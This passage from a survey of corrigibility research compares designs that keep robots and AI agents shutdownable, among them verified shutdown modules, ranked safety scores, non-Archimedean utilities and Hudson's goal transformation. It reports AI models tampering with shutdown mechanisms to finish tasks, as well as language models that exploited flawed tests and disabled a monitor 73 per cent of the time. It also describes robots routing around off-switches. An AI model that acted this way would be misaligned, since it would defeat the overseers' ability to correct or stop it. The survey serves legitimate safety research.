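Other designs add a "none of these" option. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores its confidence in each option. If only one option passes a threshold, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks the person, who can choose an option, supply the missing action or halt the robot.

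The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose the designers have 19 such cases and want the right option to pass at least 90 per cent of the time. They set the threshold at the second lowest of the model's scores for the right options, say 0.2. In a new case, the model gives 0.6 to "lower the cup", 0.3 to "an option not listed here" and 0.1 to the other three together. Two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks for help. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases, and their robots needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than robots using the other methods they tested.

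The guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are inaccurate, because poor scores let more options pass and the robot asks more often. But new situations have to resemble the past cases, and the person has to answer correctly. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time could still fail every time it carries hot coffee past someone's face, if that task is rare.

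A robot that learns from pushes could add a similar entry to its list of hypotheses, but its designers would have to supply a prior probability for the entry, a rule for calculating how likely each push would be if the entry were true, and an action for the robot to take when the entry becomes the most probable hypothesis.

In the earlier example, a sideways push had a probability of 0.003, 0.002 or 0.001 under the three listed objectives. Suppose the new entry has a starting probability of 1 per cent and treats ten kinds of push as equally likely, so that this push has a probability of 0.1 under it. One push raises the entry's probability to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the entry starts at 0.01 per cent, it takes three pushes to reach 89 per cent. If the entry treats a thousand kinds of push as equally likely, this push has a probability of 0.001 under it. The push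 is then three times as likely under "lower", and repeated pushes make the robot more certain of that false objective.

The entry contains no objective, so the robot cannot use it to calculate which action is best. Very low values of β already play a similar role, but researchers have proposed opposite responses to them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot may dismiss the push, while Zurek and colleagues have the robot return control to the person. The extra entry does not help in the hidden lamp example, because "lower" explains the push well.

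### A shutdown module that engineers can verify

An extra entry also cannot help if the error is in something the robot treats as certain, such as the reward function in Carey's games. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should not depend on the prior, the reward function or the way the robot classifies actions. The proposal has three criteria, which should hold even when those parts are wrong:

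1. A small, verified module watches for shutdown commands and can override the robot's actions.
2. The rest of the robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The robot has some small incentive to keep the module.

A button that cuts power to the motors would meet the first criterion, and might be enough for an arm bolted to a table. A robot that can move around could avoid the button, as Carey's faulty robot does by taking a route around the switch. Carey notes that this route can also represent a robot removing the parts that carry out a shutdown. In that case, even a module that works perfectly could be useless. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that some AI models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

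The third criterion is needed because an indifferent robot would give up the module for the smallest gain. If designers told the robot to settle ties in the person's favour, it would have to defer every time, because when shutting down is always worth exactly as much as the best alternative, every decision near the button is a tie. Carey considers a system that meets all three criteria feasible but does not provide one.

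### Ranking deference above usefulness

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, gives a robot an incentive to wait that does not depend on what it believes about people's preferences. The robot receives five separate scores:

- **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
- **Access to the switch:** a penalty for changing how likely the switch is to work.
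- **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution:** a penalty for side effects that change which other aims remain achievable.
- **Usefulness:** the ordinary reward for the task.

Nayebi multiplies the scores by m₁ to m₅, in descending order, and adds them up. The multipliers must satisfy

m₁ > m₃ + ½m₄ + Bm₅

m₃ > ½m₄ + Bm₅

m₄ > 2Bm₅ / c

where the usefulness score always lies between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest penalty for side effects. If B = 6 and c = 1, the multipliers 27, 15, 14, 13 and 1 are large enough.

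The earlier robot that ruled out the harmful path expected to gain 0.2 by not asking. With these multipliers, it would also lose 54 points for deference if it acted without approval, so it waits. The proof uses only the limit on the usefulness score, so it holds whatever the robot believes about the path. A robot with Carey's sign error would therefore wait too, as long as its designers clipped the faulty score to the same range.

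In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant that always waits gets an average payoff of 1, while the best strategy gets 7/4. But Nayebi's assistant can also send messages. If it truthfully tells the person which code it has, she can make the right choice every time, and the average payoff from waiting rises to 2.

The design still depends on measuring the scores correctly. Nayebi proves that small errors lead to a small chance of failure. With the multipliers above and perfect planning, that chance is at most about 9 per cent if the error in the total score never exceeds 0.01 in any possible situation. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because a robot that recognises almost every stop command but misses one unusual kind could have a tiny average error and a very large maximum error.

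Over many rounds, the multipliers also have to outweigh anything the robot could gain later. Raising them is enough only if the robot discounts future rewards steeply. With c = 1, each round has to count for less than a third as much as the one before, or the designers have to clip the rewards. But steep discounting weakens the guarantee. If each round counts for 0.3 times as much as the one before, the upper limit on the chance of failure contains a factor of about 73,000 after ten rounds, so even a tiny error makes that limit meaningless.

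Nayebi acknowledges that designers still have to set the gaps between multipliers by hand and that the caution score does not yet cover robots' continuous movements. An attacker could also overwrite the scores. No general procedure can determine whether an altered system will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

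Benavoli and colleagues also rank shutdown above the task, but they rely on the robot's uncertainty to make it defer on everything else. They argue that a safe robot needs uncertainty, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities.

In 1,000 simulations testing the first requirement, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that relied on a single best guess never deferred. Robots with even a rough estimate of their uncertainty sometimes did, and the different ways of estimating it led to similar decisions.

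Preferences are complete if a person can rank any two options or call them equally good. Suppose a fast path scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance from the woman's body, while a slow path scores 1 and 3. If she cannot rank them, forcing her to choose makes her look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot learn two utilities, prefer a path only if it does better on both, and take no action if neither path does. They prove that acting alone is then never better than waiting for a rational person. They expect such a robot to defer more often, and learning several utilities is harder than learning one.

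The third term comes from the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers: enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown command and 4 for each task it completes. If evading shutdown would let it complete 26 more tasks, it evades, because those tasks are worth 104. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed. With an infinite bonus, the robot could not tell a good task from a poor one, because infinity plus 4 is no larger than infinity plus 3.

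Non-Archimedean utilities avoid both problems by ranking compliance with the person's shutdown instruction strictly above the task. The robot considers the task only when its options tie on compliance, so no number of tasks can outweigh a command to stop. Nayebi's multipliers approximate this ranking with finite numbers, so that design needs a limit on the usefulness score.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the top level into the robot instead of having the robot learn it from people's choices. If the training data left out what the person had asked for, the robot would learn only whether people chose shutdown more often than not, and might try to cause or prevent shutdowns. Their proof assumes that people make mistakes about the task but not about the shutdown instruction. That assumption would fail if a child played with the switch.

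Absolute priorities are less practical for vaguer rules. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else could never drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues consider a shutdown instruction clear enough to avoid this problem, provided something can bring the system to a safe state. An autopilot, for example, needs a pilot who can take over. They leave how to implement the utilities to future work.

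### A goal that accepts changes

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, starts from almost any goal, right or wrong, and changes how the robot values accepting an update, such as a new goal or a command to shut down. The robot can refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent them. If it accepts one, it receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus.

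Hudson illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. The robot can first take a detour to press a button that disables the requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, taking the detour subtracts 1, a request arrives half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original value | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
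| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The original robot goes directly to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour instead. The transformed robot goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown. It gets its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so it cannot increase that reward by changing its goal afterwards.

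Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The proof covers goals that place no value on the robot keeping its present goal. The performance claim also assumes that an action has the same results whatever the robot's goal. An extended version discourages the robot from creating other agents that resist updates, but the designers must know which actions would create them.

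In one experiment, three language models could pass a set of coding tasks only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models had information that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning this. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when Hudson's prompt described the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat in 92 per cent of cases, so the prompt made them accept shutdown but did not make them more honest about the task.

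The method relies on the robot's predictions of each action's value and on a secure channel for updates. Interfering with the channel must also reduce the robot's reward at least slightly. In Carey's game, if a route around the switch earned an extra 0.01, the robot would still take it for the reward after the transformation, and would avoid the switch as a side effect. Hudson acknowledges that such side effects can happen, and that a robot may do serious damage before anyone requests an update. Whoever controls the channel could also replace a good goal with a harmful one.

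### Human mistakes and design mistakes

| Remedy | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hypothesis space | It contains the truth and gives it enough probability | The robot's first guess |
| Pessimism with a mentor | The true world is among the models, and the mentor is trustworthy | The designers' list of dangers |
| "An option not listed here" | Past cases resemble new ones, and people answer accurately | The language model's confidence |
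| Verified module | The module, and the robot's incentives towards it | The prior and the task reward |
| Five ranked scores | The measurement of the four safety scores | The usefulness score, within its limits |
| Shutdown on its own level | The robot recognises the instruction and can stop safely | What it believes about the task |
| Transformed goal | The update channel and the predicted values | The original goal |

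The last four remedies depend less on the robot's beliefs about what people want and more on the person giving the commands. Nayebi illustrates the risk with an overseer who approves everything. If an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, a fully corrigible robot waits for approval, receives it and takes the action, even though shutting down would do less harm. To prove that the robot benefits people on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer stops it whenever stopping is better and that shutting down at the start does no harm.

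Defenders of uncertainty object to fixed obedience for this reason. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) concludes that treating human oversight as information about the true reward can reduce the harm from a misspecified reward. A robot that treats oversight this way can give less weight to a toddler's commands. Even *The Specification Trap*, which criticises assistance games, calls them a real improvement on standard inverse reinforcement learning.

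Some supporters of shutdown rules also want limits on obedience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. It also allows a system to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe, whereas Nayebi's deference score penalises a robot for switching itself off. Constant requests for approval use up people's attention, so *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when to use limited human oversight, without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

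Critics such as Carey reply that a shutdown button that works only when the prior and reward function are sound will fail in the cases it was meant for.

In the earlier cup robot example, always waiting does 0.56 worse than acting alone if the prior is correct but the woman decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time. It does 0.98 better than acting alone if the prior leaves out the harmful case and she is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. If exactly one of these faults is present, always waiting is better when the chance that the fault is in the prior is above about 36 per cent.

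Suppose the harmful path is worth −50 instead of −6. With a correct prior and a careless person, the robot's best choice is to switch itself off, and always waiting loses 2.08. With the faulty prior and a careful person, always waiting gains 9.34. The threshold falls to about 18 per cent, so the case for a fixed rule of always waiting is stronger when a mistake would do more harm.
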